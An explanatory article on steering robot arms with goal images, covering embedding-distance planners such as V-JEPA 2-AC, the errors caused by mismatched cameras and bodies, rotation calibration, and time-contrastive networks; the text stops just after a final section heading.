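# Goal images taken from a different camera viewpoint or a different body

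## Goals given to robots as pictures

A goal image is a picture of a desired outcome, given to a robot in place of a typed command or a hand-written program. The robot compares the picture with what its camera records and looks for movements that make the two more alike. Steering a robot by camera feedback, known as visual servoing, goes back at least to the 1970s. More recent systems use a trained neural network to summarize the pictures, compare the summaries, and use a second network to predict how each possible movement would change the summary.

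A robot arm sits on a table, with a fixed camera to its left, a cup in front of it and a shelf within reach. Its owner wants the cup on the shelf, so they give the robot a picture in which the gripper has just put the cup there.

### From a picture to a distance

Comparing the two pictures pixel by pixel would work poorly, because a passing shadow can change more pixels than a cup does. The robot's software therefore runs each picture through an encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. The goal distance is the distance between the embedding of the current (or predicted) camera image and that of the goal image.

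*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta, 2025) describes a system of this kind called V-JEPA 2-AC. Its encoder has about a billion parameters and was trained on more than a million hours of internet video to predict the embeddings of hidden patches in each clip. The encoder turns a frame of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 16 by 16 cells with 1,408 numbers in each, or about 360,000 in all. The goal distance is the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers in two such grids.

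That sum includes the arm, the shelf, the wall behind it and the light on the table as well as the cup, and doesn't mark the cup as the important part. It compares each cell with the cell at the same place in the other grid.

### The planning loop

To choose a movement, the robot needs a prediction of what its camera would record afterwards. This comes from a world model, a learned model that predicts the next embedding from the present one and an action. (Some authors use the term for the encoder and the predictor together.) In V-JEPA 2-AC, the predictor is a network of about 300 million parameters, trained while the encoder stays fixed. Assran and colleagues trained it on less than 62 hours of data from Droid, a public collection of recordings in which people steer a Franka arm, a common research robot, by remote control. They used no labels for the task or for whether the attempt succeeded.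 Each action is seven numbers: the change in the gripper's position (three), its orientation (three) and how far it is open (one).

A planner then searches for the actions whose predicted result has the smallest goal distance. Written out, it minimises

$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:T}) = \lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \rVert_1$$

over the sequence of actions $a_{1:T}$. Here $z_k$ is the embedding of the current camera frame, $s_k$ the present position, orientation and opening of the gripper, $z_g$ the embedding of the goal image, and $P$ the world model's prediction after $T$ actions. For the cup, one pass through the loop runs as follows.

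1. The encoder turns the goal image, cup on shelf, into $z_g$, and the current camera frame, cup on table, into $z_k$.
2. The planner draws 800 candidate actions at random from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. A cap keeps each one to a displacement of about 13 cm, because larger movements are rare in the training data.
3. The world model predicts the embedding that each candidate would lead to, and the planner computes the L1 distance from each prediction to $z_g$.
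4. The planner keeps the ten best candidates, moves the centre and spread of its distribution to match them, and draws again. It makes ten such refinements.
5. The arm executes the action at the centre of the final distribution. The camera takes a new frame, and the search starts afresh from there.

The sampling and refining in the middle of the loop is the cross-entropy method, a general search procedure from the 1990s. It needs only a way to score guesses, not a formula for how the distance changes with the action. Each executed movement requires about 8,000 imagined ones, which took 16 seconds on a single graphics card. The idea doesn't depend on this method or on L1 distance. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared several search methods and two distances in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* and found that the cross-entropy method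 with L2 distance, which is based on squared differences, worked best. They also note that there is no theoretical guarantee that this kind of search will produce a feasible plan.

V-JEPA 2-AC ran with $T = 1$, so it planned only one action ahead. That works only if the goal distance can fall at every step. Putting a cup on a shelf does not meet this condition, because the arm must first move towards the cup, which may well take it away from the shelf. For their pick-and-place tests, Assran and colleagues therefore supplied three goal images in turn, all of which someone had to produce. The first showed the gripper holding the object, the second showed the object near its destination, and the third showed it in place. The planner worked towards them for four, ten and four steps respectively.

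Replanning after every step also compensates for much imprecision. In one reaching task, the team plotted the distance for a range of possible movements, and the plot formed a smooth bowl. Its lowest point lay in the right direction, but at about half the length of the movement needed to reach the goal. The arm would stop short if it made only that movement, but by taking a new picture and planning again, it gets there in a few more steps. In the three reaching tasks for which the team plotted the arm's path, it ended within 4 cm of the target.

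### How well it works when the picture matches

In these tests the goal image matched the robot's camera position and type of arm, so the success rates are a baseline for harder cases. Assran and colleagues ran V-JEPA 2-AC on Franka arms in two labs that do not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. Averaged over the labs, it reached a target position in 100% of trials, grasped a cup in 65% and a box in 25%, and carried either object to a position in 75%. Pick-and-place succeeded in 80% of trials with the cup and 65% with the box. Octo, a robot policy that the team had fine-tuned to act on goal images directly, without planning, succeeded in 15% and 10% of pick-and-place trials, respectively. V-JEPA 2-AC's success rate with the cup was higher for pick-and-place than for grasping alone, even though pick-and-place includes grasping, but with so few trials the difference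 means little.

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), the newest system in this line, does without intermediate pictures. It trains world models of up to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 robot platforms, keeps the same L1 objective, and searches five steps ahead. Given one final goal image, the largest model grasped the object in 67% of trials, held it in the air to the end in 50%, and completed pick-and-place in 27%. The last figure does not mean that the model is worse than V-JEPA 2-AC, which had two extra pictures to guide it. In simulation, *Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports 86.1% success over 108 reaching, picking, rotating and placing cases, against 35.2% for a planner built on V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of Meta's encoder. Again, the goal pictures came from the same three views as the robot's observations. Planners can fail often even with a perfectly matched goal,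 so a failure with a mismatched goal is not necessarily caused by the mismatch.

### The same distance as a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a score called a reward, and over many attempts adjusts its policy, the network that maps observations to actions, to collect more reward. The goal distance can also serve as this reward if its sign is reversed, so that the score rises as the camera image gets closer to the goal image. The arithmetic hardly changes from planning, since the planning algorithm that Zholus and colleagues write out ranks its candidates by the same negated distance, written as $R$.

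A planner and a reinforcement learner compute the distance to the goal image at different times. The planner computes it on predicted embeddings before the arm moves, and a new goal image takes effect at the next step without any training. The reinforcement learner computes it on images from actual or simulated attempts, and the results are used to update the policy's weights. Suppose the distance is smallest in the wrong place, with the gripper beside the shelf and the cup still on the table. The planner heads there immediately, and the reinforcement learner learns to go there. Replanning corrects errors in prediction, but not this error in the distance.

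In a simulator, the designer can compute the reward without using pictures. Zholus and colleagues score their simulated reaching tasks by how much the gripper has reduced its true distance to the target, which is available from the simulator. That distance is not available for a real arm with only a camera.

### Same or different camera, same or different body

An agent's embodiment is its body, including its shape, joints, gripper or hand, and the motions it can make. Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2007), in *Correspondence Mapping Induced State and Action Metrics for Robotic Imitation*, list degrees of freedom (the number of independent ways a body can move), morphology, constraints and affordances (what the body can do with the things around it) as aspects of embodiment. A human hand and a two-fingered gripper differ in all of these, while two arms of the same model with different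 grippers differ in some.

A goal image can therefore depart from the robot's situation in its camera, in the body it shows, or in both.

| | The robot's own camera | Another camera |
|---|---|---|
| **The robot's own body** | The fixed camera photographs the arm as it sets the cup on the shelf. | Someone standing in the doorway photographs the arm with a phone as it sets the cup on the shelf. |
| **Another body** | A person reaches in front of the fixed camera and sets the cup on the shelf by hand. | A video shows a person putting a cup on a shelf in some other kitchen. |

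The planning loop assumes the top left case, in which the goal image records something the robot did. The goal embedding therefore lies in the robot's reachable set, which is the set of all embeddings it can produce with its own camera and body. If the light and background have not changed, the goal distance can in principle fall to zero. In the table's other cases, the goal may lie outside the reachable set. If it does, some distance remains even at the best state the robot can reach, called the residual distance.

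An encoder could avoid the problem by ignoring differences in viewpoint and body. Viewpoint invariance means that images of the same moment from different cameras get nearly the same embedding. Time-contrastive networks, an earlier family of encoders, are trained for this. Embodiment invariance means that the same task state gets nearly the same embedding whichever body is in the picture. Training on ordinary video guarantees neither property. Assran and colleagues chose their camera position by trial and error, and in a separate test, the directions of the movements their planner inferred rotated as the camera moved around the table.

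A change of body may matter more than it first appears, because a goal image is largely a picture of the arm. Zholus and colleagues built a simulated pushing task in which the arm starts and finishes in the same pose, so only the object's position distinguishes the goal from the start. Their models began to reach target poses after about $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations of training, but none pushed the object towards its target until around $10^{22}$. The whole difference may be due to pushing being harder to predict than free movement. But the result is also consistent with the arm's pose being the easiest part of a goal image to act on, and that part changes when a human hand replaces the arm.

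### Why people want goals that do not match

A matched goal image can only be taken after the task has been done once. Zholus and colleagues recorded theirs by running the arm through a preset motion and placing the object in its grasp by hand. For the cup, the owner would have to drive the arm to the shelf, put the cup between its fingers, take the picture, return everything to the table and then ask the robot to begin. That is reasonable for testing a planner, and perhaps for setting up a job that repeats many times in front of a fixed camera, but it is impractical for a single cup. In *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022) write that having a human complete the task first amounts to "defeating the purpose of having autonomous robots". They tried images from the internet, hand sketches and short descriptions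 instead, with promising results on simulated tasks and real-world datasets.

Goal images from a different camera or body are much easier to get than images from the robot's own camera. Anyone can photograph a tidy shelf with a phone, or film themselves putting a cup away. There is also far more existing internet video than robot video. Meta's encoder was trained on over a million hours of internet video, while *RoboJEPA* uses about 15,000 hours of robot recordings from 23 public datasets.

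Language is the obvious alternative to goal images, and Assran and colleagues concede that it may be a more natural way to instruct a robot outside the laboratory. But *Put the cup on the shelf* doesn't specify which shelf, or where on it. A picture specifies both, along with unneeded details such as the position of the spoon beside the cup. *RT-Sketch* (2024) argues that language can be ambiguous and images over-specified, and proposes line drawings as a middle way. Other work keeps the demonstration and changes the goal. *Demo-JEPA* (2026) takes a demonstration by one body and infers an embedding suited to another. A planner then pursues this translated goal using the usual latent distance.

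Any translation from human to robot depends on which state of the robot counts as the same as a given state of the human. Imitation research has called this the correspondence problem since at least *The Correspondence Problem* (2002), a chapter in a book on imitation in animals and artifacts. In *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn define a correspondence as two relations, one between the states of two agents and one between their sequences of actions, such that corresponding actions begun in corresponding states end in corresponding states. The relations need not be one-to-one or cover every state and action. A robot without legs can still copy a person's wave, and dolphins that imitated human trainers used their tails to match the trainers' legs. The imitator's task is to find a correspondence and then act so that the total dissimilarity between the two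 behaviours is as small as possible. How dissimilarity is measured depends on what an observer cares about. The measure may ignore actions and count only states, and if it also treats the behaviour as a single step, only the end result matters, as with a goal image. The robot then need not copy the turn of a human wrist, but it must rely on the embedding alone to determine whether five human fingers round a cup and two steel ones are the same state.

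## How a different camera changes the goal distance and the planned movement

Changing the camera can cause two separate problems, even when the body, the cup and the shelf stay the same. If the goal image comes from camera B while the robot uses camera A, the goal distance can be smallest when the cup is in the wrong place. If the goal image and the robot's view come from the same camera, the goal distance is sound, but from some camera positions the world model wrongly predicts which way an action moves the arm, so the planner picks a movement in the wrong direction. Taking a new picture after every step helps a great deal with this second problem but doesn't help with the first.

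### A goal photographed by another camera

Suppose that camera A faces the shelf from 80 cm away and its image covers an 80 cm width of shelf. If the image is divided into 16 columns, as in V-JEPA 2-AC, each column covers 5 cm of shelf. The owner takes the goal photo with a phone from the same distance, pointing the same way, but 20 cm further to the right. The results below are derived from camera geometry, not measured.

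An idealised camera puts a point at

$$u = f\,\frac{X}{Z}$$

pixels from the centre of the picture, where $X$ is the point's sideways distance from the camera's line of sight, $Z$ its distance in front of the camera, and $f$ the focal length in pixels (here 256). The right spot for the cup lies 12.5 cm to the right of camera A's line of sight, so the cup appears 40 pixels right of centre, in column 11. For the phone, the same spot lies 7.5 cm to the left. There the cup appears 24 pixels left of centre, in column 7.

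The goal distance here is the sum of the differences between the two pictures, cell by cell. For simplicity, the cup fills one cell, a cup cell and a bare shelf cell differ by an amount $c$, and everything else is ignored. When the cup is in the right spot, the robot's picture shows the cup in column 11 and bare shelf in column 7, while the goal image shows the reverse, so the distance is $2c$. When the cup is 20 cm too far to the left, it appears in column 7 of the robot's picture and the distance is zero. The right spot scores no better than any other spot outside column 7.

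With a real encoder, the distance changes more gradually, because each cell's numbers also depend on what surrounds it. That is presumably why the goal distance in V-JEPA 2-AC's reaching test formed a smooth bowl instead of being flat everywhere except at one point. But if the bowl's lowest point were at column 7, its smoothness would only guide the arm to the wrong place more reliably.

The size of the error depends on how the two cameras stand to each other. If they point the same way, the cup ends up wrong by exactly the displacement between them. If both face the centre of a table from the same distance and height, but one stands an angle $\varphi$ further round, the matching spot is the true one turned by $\varphi$ about the centre. The error is then

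$$2r\sin(\varphi/2)$$

for a goal at distance $r$ from the centre. With $r$ at 20 cm, this gives about 10 cm at 30 degrees, 28 cm at 90 degrees, and 40 cm for two cameras facing each other. A goal in the exact centre of the table would come out right from any angle, which could flatter a careless test.

Moving the phone closer causes a different error. From 40 cm, a cup 8 cm wide is 51 pixels wide in the image instead of 26. The cup is that wide in camera A's image only if the arm holds it 40 cm from the lens, in mid-air and 40 cm short of the shelf.

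Cropping or sliding the goal photo does not fix this, since things at different depths shift by different amounts. With the phone 20 cm to the right, the shelf shifts by four columns, a wall 160 cm away by two, and an elbow 40 cm from the camera by eight. To match its shifted image, the whole arm would have to move 20 cm sideways, but its base is bolted down. No reachable pose matches the goal, so the planner settles on a compromise between cells that match best at different arm positions. The wall and the light add a mismatch that moving the arm cannot correct. This mismatch does not affect the plan if it is the same for every candidate, because the cross-entropy method only ranks them. But it varies between candidates when the arm covers part of the background. If a stretch of wall matches the goal badly, a planner can lower the distance by holding the forearm in front of it.

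### Why the cells matter

The effect of a different camera depends on how strictly the embedding ties each object to its position in the image, and some of the best planners use embeddings that do this very strictly. Terver and colleagues compared encoders from the V-JEPA family with DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learned from still images, and found that the DINO encoders led to better plans. They attribute this to DINO's sharper separation of objects, which means that a moving object changes only a few cells and the predictor can learn its motion more easily. The same property should make a goal image from another camera more misleading.

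Zholus and colleagues use one fixed camera to the left of the arm and another on its wrist, and they train the predictor by comparing each cell with the same cell of the same view. A person who takes the goal image with a phone from a doorway has no image to compare with the wrist view.

Another option is to merge the cells before comparing them. *Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation* (2026) describes a planner for mobile robots that pools the grid into one summary and scores each candidate by how similar its summary is to the pooled goal. Pooling makes the comparison less dependent on which cell holds the cup. A mobile robot loses little by this, since its camera travels with it and its task is to reach the place where the goal photo was taken. An arm under a fixed camera loses more, because the cup's cell is most of the information it needs from the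 goal image.

### What tests of these planners cover

There seem to be no measured tests of goals from a second camera for V-JEPA 2-AC, DINO-WM (a planner built on DINOv2) or the related models that Terver and colleagues study. Terver and colleagues take their goals, as is usual, from an expert policy, recorded data or states sampled in the simulator. The errors worked out above are therefore geometric predictions for a strictly cell-by-cell distance, and nobody seems to have checked how far real encoders depart from them.

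The closest tests change visual properties other than the camera viewpoint. In *stable-worldmodel-v1*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) retrained DINO-WM on Push-T, a simulated task in which a small tool pushes a T-shaped block onto a marked outline. It succeeded in 94% of episodes under the original conditions. When they changed one property at a time, success fell to between 4% and 20%, including 10% with a new background colour and 4% with a different tool size. These figures are discouraging because a new viewpoint changes the background, apparent sizes and positions together. But they may overstate the effect of appearance, since the planner also did poorly with the scene unchanged when the goals came from a random policy instead of an expert's demonstrations, succeeding in only 12% of episodes.

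In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) paired several frozen encoders with identical predictors and planners and degraded the camera image with corruption and occlusion. V-JEPA 2.1 completed 83 of 180 episodes with degraded images, compared with 12 for VideoPrism and 1 for VideoMAEv2, two video encoders trained by other methods. These results provide little evidence about changing the camera, because noise or a grey block corrupts the contents of a cell without moving the cup in the image.

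In the same study, the team also deleted random chunks of video. VideoPrism's embeddings barely changed, with a cosine similarity above 0.98 to the originals, but a classifier using them identified the action in only 2.7% of clips. V-JEPA 2.1's embeddings changed more, yet a classifier using them identified the action in 46.1%. An encoder that gives two camera views nearly the same embedding is therefore not necessarily good for planning, because it may also give nearly the same embedding to a cup on the shelf and a cup on the table.

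### One camera, wrong direction

The other fault can occur even with a single camera. V-JEPA 2-AC's actions are displacements along axes fixed to the robot's base. A five-centimetre movement along one of these axes may appear as a movement to the right in one camera's image and away from the lens in another's. The world model's input doesn't include the camera's position, so the model has to infer the direction of the axes from the image. Assran and colleagues point out that the robot's base is often out of frame, which leaves the direction undetermined.

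The model was trained only on the left-hand camera views in Droid. Training on the left and right views together, without giving the model the camera's position, made performance worse. The paper doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that cameras on opposite sides of a table show the same sideways movement in opposite directions. A predictor that gives one answer per input, and cannot infer the camera's side from the picture, has to compromise between the two. Adding data from more cameras would then make its predictions vaguer, unless it also learns which camera took each picture.

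### How the error changes with the camera's angle

Assran and colleagues measured the effect directly by placing the camera at different angles around the centre of the table, with 0 degrees at the robot's base and 90 degrees to its left. They tried positions between roughly 35 and 85 degrees, on the same side as the training cameras. At each position, the arm moved randomly in the horizontal plane for 201 steps. For each pair of neighbouring frames, they treated the later frame as the goal, found the single action that would minimise the goal distance from the earlier frame, and compared it with the action the arm had made. Both frames came from the same camera and showed the same arm, so any error had to come from the world model's predictions of what actions do.

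This gave 200 pairs of inferred and real actions for each camera. With the inferred actions as the rows of a matrix $A$ and the real ones as the rows of $B$, each with two horizontal components, they solved a least-squares problem for the 2-by-2 matrix that best turns one into the other:

$$W^\star = \arg\min_{W} \lVert AW - B \rVert_2$$

The mean absolute prediction error was about 1.6 cm on real movements of about 5 cm, which they take as a sign that the error is systematic. They give this figure directly after the fit, so it is probably the error that remains after applying $W^\star$. If so, the fit captures most of the discrepancy, but any linear correction would still leave an error of about a third of a typical movement.

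The fitted matrices were close to rotations, up to a fixed scale. Their condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest stretch to its smallest, was about 1.5, compared with 1 for a pure rotation. To get a single angle for each camera, Assran and colleagues took the singular value decomposition $W^\star = U\Sigma V^\top$, which separates turning from stretching, and kept only the turning part, $UV^\top$.

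The resulting angle was almost a linear function of the camera's position. A model whose predictions always fit the same camera angle, whatever the picture showed, would produce such a line, with one degree of error for each degree that the camera moved. A model that partly adjusted for the viewpoint would produce a shallower line. Assran and colleagues do not state the slope, but the near-linearity makes the error predictable, and there may be a camera position with little or no error. One way to look for it is to try out camera positions by hand, as they did before their main experiments.

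### How far visual feedback makes up for a rotation

The cost of a rotation follows from the law of cosines. Suppose the gripper is a distance $d$ from its target and makes a step of length $s$ in a direction that is wrong by an angle $\theta$. Its new distance $d'$ satisfies

$$d'^2 = d^2 - 2ds\cos\theta + s^2$$

Only the middle term reduces the gripper's distance to the target, and it shrinks to zero as $\theta$ approaches 90 degrees. The table applies the formula to a gripper 20 cm from its target, so all its figures are calculated rather than measured.

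| Rotation error | Distance left after one 5 cm step | Fraction left after a step of half the distance | Path length with very short steps, relative to a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 15.0 cm | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 30° | 15.9 cm | 0.62 | 1.2 |
| 60° | 18.0 cm | 0.87 | 2.0 |
| 90° | 20.6 cm | 1.12 | never arrives |

At 30 degrees, the error reduces the first step's progress toward the goal by less than a centimetre. The arm replans from its actual position, so the error on the next step is still 30 degrees rather than 60. The gripper approaches along a curve because each step is slightly off to the same side. This fits the reaching tests by Assran and colleagues, in which the distance to the goal fell at every step, though by less than it could have. They attribute the shortfall to the rotation.

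When the error in direction is close to 90 degrees, replanning no longer helps. Each new picture leads to another step that goes almost entirely sideways, and the gripper circles its target or drifts outwards. A 5 cm step from 20 cm away brings the gripper closer only if the error is below about 83 degrees. The limit falls as the gripper approaches the target, and from 5 cm away the same step helps only if the error is below 60 degrees. A planner that always tried to cover the whole remaining distance would have that 60-degree limit at every distance, while one that covered half of it would have a limit of about 75 degrees. The half-length movements that V-JEPA 2-AC proposed in one reaching task may therefore protect it somewhat against a badly placed camera.

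A gripper that eventually reaches the goal may still take too many steps. If each step is half as long as the remaining distance, a gripper that starts 20 cm away gets within 4 cm in three steps with no rotation. It needs four steps with a rotation of 30 degrees and twelve with 60 degrees. The pick-and-place tests allowed four steps for the first goal image and ten for the second.

Small errors seem to be common enough to test for. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark for policies that turn images and typed instructions directly into actions, includes rotations of 2 to 25 degrees about the vertical axis to imitate poor calibration between camera and arm. At 25 degrees, the formula leaves the gripper 15.6 cm from its target after the first step instead of 15.0 cm, a difference that hardly matters when the gripper is moving through empty space.

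Errors in movement do more harm when the task involves contact with objects. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies planners whose commands are distorted on the way to the motors, with rotations of up to 45 degrees and changes of scale. The cause differs from a badly placed camera, but the effect on the planner is similar, since actions don't do what the world model predicts. The paper tests LeWorldModel, a small planner trained from pixels, on three simulated tasks. In TwoRoom, where a dot has to find its way through a door, distortion lowered success only from 76.0% to 75.2%. In Push-T success fell from 87.3% to 65.0%, and in a task of moving a cube it fell from 52.0% to 37.8%. The dot can steer back if it strays, but when a tool pushes a block the wrong way, the planner has to move the block back while its commands are still distorted.

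### Measuring the rotation and undoing it

Because the error is mostly a rotation, Assran and colleagues propose a calibration. Before its task, the robot would make random movements and solve the least-squares problem above. It would then apply the fitted rotation to every inferred action before sending it to the controller. This would require no labeling, because the robot's movements are already known. They did not use this calibration in their own experiments, so their reported success rates depend on a well-chosen camera position. The fit they tested covers only horizontal movement, and it would need to be repeated whenever the camera moved.

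Li and colleagues' ACTUS method offers some evidence that this kind of correction can work. It leaves the world model unchanged, searches for the distortion of the commands that best explains what the camera has recorded, and plans through the inverse of that distortion. Success rose from 65.0% to 86.2% in Push-T, almost the undistorted level, but only from 37.8% to 43.2% with the cube. On a real arm with its base joint 10 degrees off, the method used the wrist camera's images to estimate the offset at 10.1 degrees, which the joint sensors did not detect. Correcting for it reduced the reaching error from 36–38 mm to 3.0–5.5 mm. The arm made that reach without replanning, and one would expect a smaller improvement for an arm that keeps taking new pictures.

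In Push-T, ACTUS regained 21.2 points with four adjustable numbers, while a general linear correction with 110 regained only 12.8. That favours calibrating with a rotation and perhaps a scale over anything more flexible. Applying the correction from the start, without first testing for a distortion, lowered success on the undistorted cube task by 7.5 points, because the method corrected for some of the world model's ordinary errors as if they were a distortion. V-JEPA 2-AC's leftover 1.6 cm could cause the same problem in a calibration if the robot made too few test movements. The simulated results pooled 50 episodes with the same distortion. A single robot working through one episode after another got 86% of the available gain within sixteen episodes.

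*Self-Calibrating Vision-Agent-Action* (2026) describes a robot that makes test movements before it starts. It sends small commands through each channel and measures how far the gripper tip moves, which gives a local map from commands to displacements. This map shows how commands move the arm, while Assran and colleagues' proposal would measure how wrong the world model is about that movement. A robot with a perfect command map could still plan in the wrong direction if its world model is wrong.

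This kind of calibration cannot correct for a goal photographed from the doorway, because it compares frames that the robot's own camera took during the test movements with each other, and those frames contain no information about where the phone was. Even with a perfectly calibrated model, the arm would still move to the spot 20 cm to the left of where the cup belongs, though it would take a straighter path there.

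## Time-contrastive networks: learning to ignore the viewpoint

With a viewpoint-invariant encoder, a goal photo taken from the doorway would cause no problem, and nobody would need to know where the phone had been. In *Time-Contrastive Networks*, Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017) trained an encoder for this purpose without labels. They relied on the fact that two cameras filming the same event record the same state of the world at the same instant, however different the pictures look.

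### Pulling views together and pushing moments apart

Two people with smartphones can collect the training video. For the pouring experiments, one person poured and filmed from their own viewpoint while the other moved around and filmed them, and an app synchronized the two recordings. Each instant therefore has two images that show the same hand and cup but differ in angle, scale, blur and background.

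Training takes three images at a time. The anchor is a frame from one camera, and the positive is the other camera's frame from the same instant. The negative is a frame from a different moment of the same recording, often one that looks almost identical to the anchor. With $f(x)$ for the embedding of image $x$, the network should satisfy

$$\lVert f(x^a) - f(x^p) \rVert_2^2 + \alpha < \lVert f(x^a) - f(x^n) \rVert_2^2$$

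where $a$, $p$ and $n$ stand for anchor, positive and negative, and $\alpha$ is a margin, here 0.2. If three images break this rule, the loss is the amount by which they break it, and training adjusts the network to reduce that amount. This triplet loss comes from face recognition, where the anchor and the positive are two photos of one person.

Suppose the embedding has only two numbers. The anchor is the fixed camera's image of the cup on the shelf, at (0.2, 0.5). The positive is the phone's image from the same instant, at (0.8, 0.5). The negative is the fixed camera's image from half a second earlier, when the cup was still just above the shelf, at (0.2, 0.6). The squared distance from the anchor is 0.36 to the positive and 0.01 to the negative, so the loss is 0.36 + 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.55. An untrained encoder would typically do this, because changing the camera alters far more of the picture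 than moving the cup slightly. If training moves the anchor, positive and negative to (0.5, 0.3), (0.6, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.8), the squared distances become 0.01 and 0.25. The rule then holds, since 0.01 + 0.2 = 0.21 is less than 0.25, and the loss is zero.

The real embedding has 32 numbers for the whole image instead of V-JEPA 2-AC's grid of cells, so the column where the cup appears affects the embedding only if the network has learned to encode it.

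### What the embedding keeps

Training needs both pressures. If it only pulled simultaneous frames together, the network could give every image the same embedding. The margin prevents this, because identical embeddings would produce a loss of 0.2 on every triplet. If training only pushed different moments apart, the network could distinguish them by anything that changes over time, including the drift of a hand-held phone. The other camera's recording doesn't contain that drift, so encoding it would move the embeddings of simultaneous frames apart.

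A simplified case makes this easier to see. Assume that the embedding has separate parts for the camera, the state of the task and the body, and that the negative comes from the anchor's own fixed camera. The anchor and positive then differ only in the camera part, and the anchor and negative only in the state part, so the rule becomes

$$\lVert \Delta_{\text{camera}} \rVert^2 + \alpha < \lVert \Delta_{\text{state}} \rVert^2$$

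Training can satisfy the inequality by shrinking the camera part, enlarging the state part, or both. When two neighbouring frames differ only in how full a cup is, the network has to encode how full the cup is. The inequality doesn't include the body part, because the same hand appears in all three images.

The network may therefore also keep irrelevant things if both cameras record them changing. A lamp switched on halfway through the video would separate early frames from late ones just as well as the cup does. Sermanet and colleagues list lighting among the things the network learns to ignore, but the argument covers only differences in lighting between the two cameras.

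"Time-Contrastive Networks" also tests a single-view variant for ordinary video. The positive is a frame within 0.2 seconds of the anchor, and the negative lies outside a window of twice that length. Because all three images come from one camera, the camera part cancels out of the inequality, as the body part does, so training does not remove the viewpoint.

### Testing the embedding on pouring videos

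Sermanet and colleagues trained the encoder on 133 clips of people pouring, about 11 minutes of video, and tested it on 30 others. They matched each frame of one test video to the frame of another with the nearest embedding. The alignment error measures how far the matched frame is from the corresponding point in the action, relative to the video's length. The attribute errors measure how often the two frames differ on a fact about the scene, adjusted for how common each answer is.

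| Error (%) | Random frame | ImageNet features | Single-view | Multi-view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 28.1 | 29.8 | 25.8 | 18.8 |
| Hand touching the container | 49.9 | 47.4 | 12.6 | 7.8 |
| Container within pouring distance | 48.9 | 45.2 | 14.4 | 10.0 |
| Tilt of the container (four angles) | 74.5 | 71.8 | 41.2 | 34.8 |
| Liquid flowing | 49.2 | 48.8 | 21.6 | 22.7 |
| Liquid in the receiving cup | 48.4 | 49.2 | 31.9 | 31.5 |

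The ImageNet features come from a network trained to name objects in photographs. They were hardly better than a random choice, even though the time-contrastive encoder started from the early layers of the same kind of network. Both time-contrastive variants learned a lot about pouring from 11 minutes of video. The second camera lowered the errors for contact, distance and tilt by four to six points but made almost no difference for the liquid. Its clearest benefit was in alignment, where the single-view variant also did worse than an older method that learns whether frames are in the right order (22.8%).

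This test mixes viewpoint with everything else that varies between videos. Park, Lee and Sohn (2025) test viewpoint more directly in *Bootstrap Your Own Views*, using first-person and outside videos of people breaking eggs. They trained a simple classifier to identify the phase of the action from the embedding and scored it by F1, which penalizes both missed and false detections and has a maximum of 100. When the classifier was trained on both viewpoints, single-view time-contrastive embeddings scored 56.9 and multi-view ones 59.9. When it was trained only on first-person frames and tested on outside frames, the single-view score fell to 18.6, no better than the 18.9 from an untrained network's features, while the multi-view score was 48.7. In the reverse direction, single-view embeddings scored 35.6 and multi-view ones 56.9.

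Park and colleagues' own method reached 75.0 on the harder crossing without synchronised recordings. It hides most frames of a video and predicts their embeddings using another video of the same action from the other viewpoint. The two videos therefore don't have to be synchronised, but training still needs both viewpoints.

### Following a human video frame by frame

To teach a robot a task, Sermanet and colleagues used the embedding as a reward. A person performs the task once in front of one camera, and the encoder turns each frame $t$ of that video into an embedding $\mathbf{v}_t$. As the robot tries the task, the encoder turns its own camera's frames into $\mathbf{w}_t$. The reward at each step is

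$$R(\mathbf{v}_t, \mathbf{w}_t) = -\alpha \lVert \mathbf{w}_t - \mathbf{v}_t \rVert_2^2 - \beta \sqrt{\gamma + \lVert \mathbf{w}_t - \mathbf{v}_t \rVert_2^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights found by experiment ($\alpha$ is no longer the margin) and $\gamma$ is a small constant. The squared term dominates when the embeddings are far apart and produces large corrections early in training. Close to the target, the squared term becomes almost flat, and the steeper square-root term guides the fine adjustments.

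Both terms depend only on the distance to the goal, but the goal changes with every frame. A video therefore supplies the intermediate goals that V-JEPA 2-AC's testers had to photograph separately. It also fixes the timing, so a robot that pours perfectly but starts a second late loses reward, because it is always compared with a frame from one second later in the pour.

### The pouring experiment

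In the main robot test, the demonstration was a single video of a person pouring liquid. A KUKA arm with seven joints had to pour orange beads in front of its own camera, so the camera, the body and the contents of the cup all differed from the demonstration.

Sermanet and colleagues trained a new encoder for this on about an hour of multi-view video. About 20 minutes showed people pouring, another 20 showed them handling cups and bottles in other ways, such as moving them or tipping them over, and the last 20 showed robot arms handling cups. The robot footage did not have to include successful pours. The arm then learned by trial and error in rounds of ten attempts, starting from random movements with extra variation in the wrist.

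At first the arm missed the cup and spilled a large part of the beads. After ten iterations, or 100 attempts, it poured consistently and got most of the possible 189 g into the cup. With a different human demonstration, it needed 20 iterations. The arm failed to learn the task when its rewards came from the single-view embedding, the frame-order method or ImageNet features, although the first two had been trained on the same footage. Each result is an average of four runs.

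This is good evidence that distance in embedding space can guide a robot when the camera and body both change. The comparison with the other encoders is somewhat harder to interpret, because the learning algorithm used the embedding in both the reward and its description of the robot's state. A poor embedding may therefore have hurt the arm's performance in two ways.

In a simulated task, an arm learned to move plates from one dish rack to another, also in ten iterations of ten attempts. The demonstrator steered a free-floating gripper in virtual reality, so the difference between the bodies was much smaller.

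### Copying a person's posture

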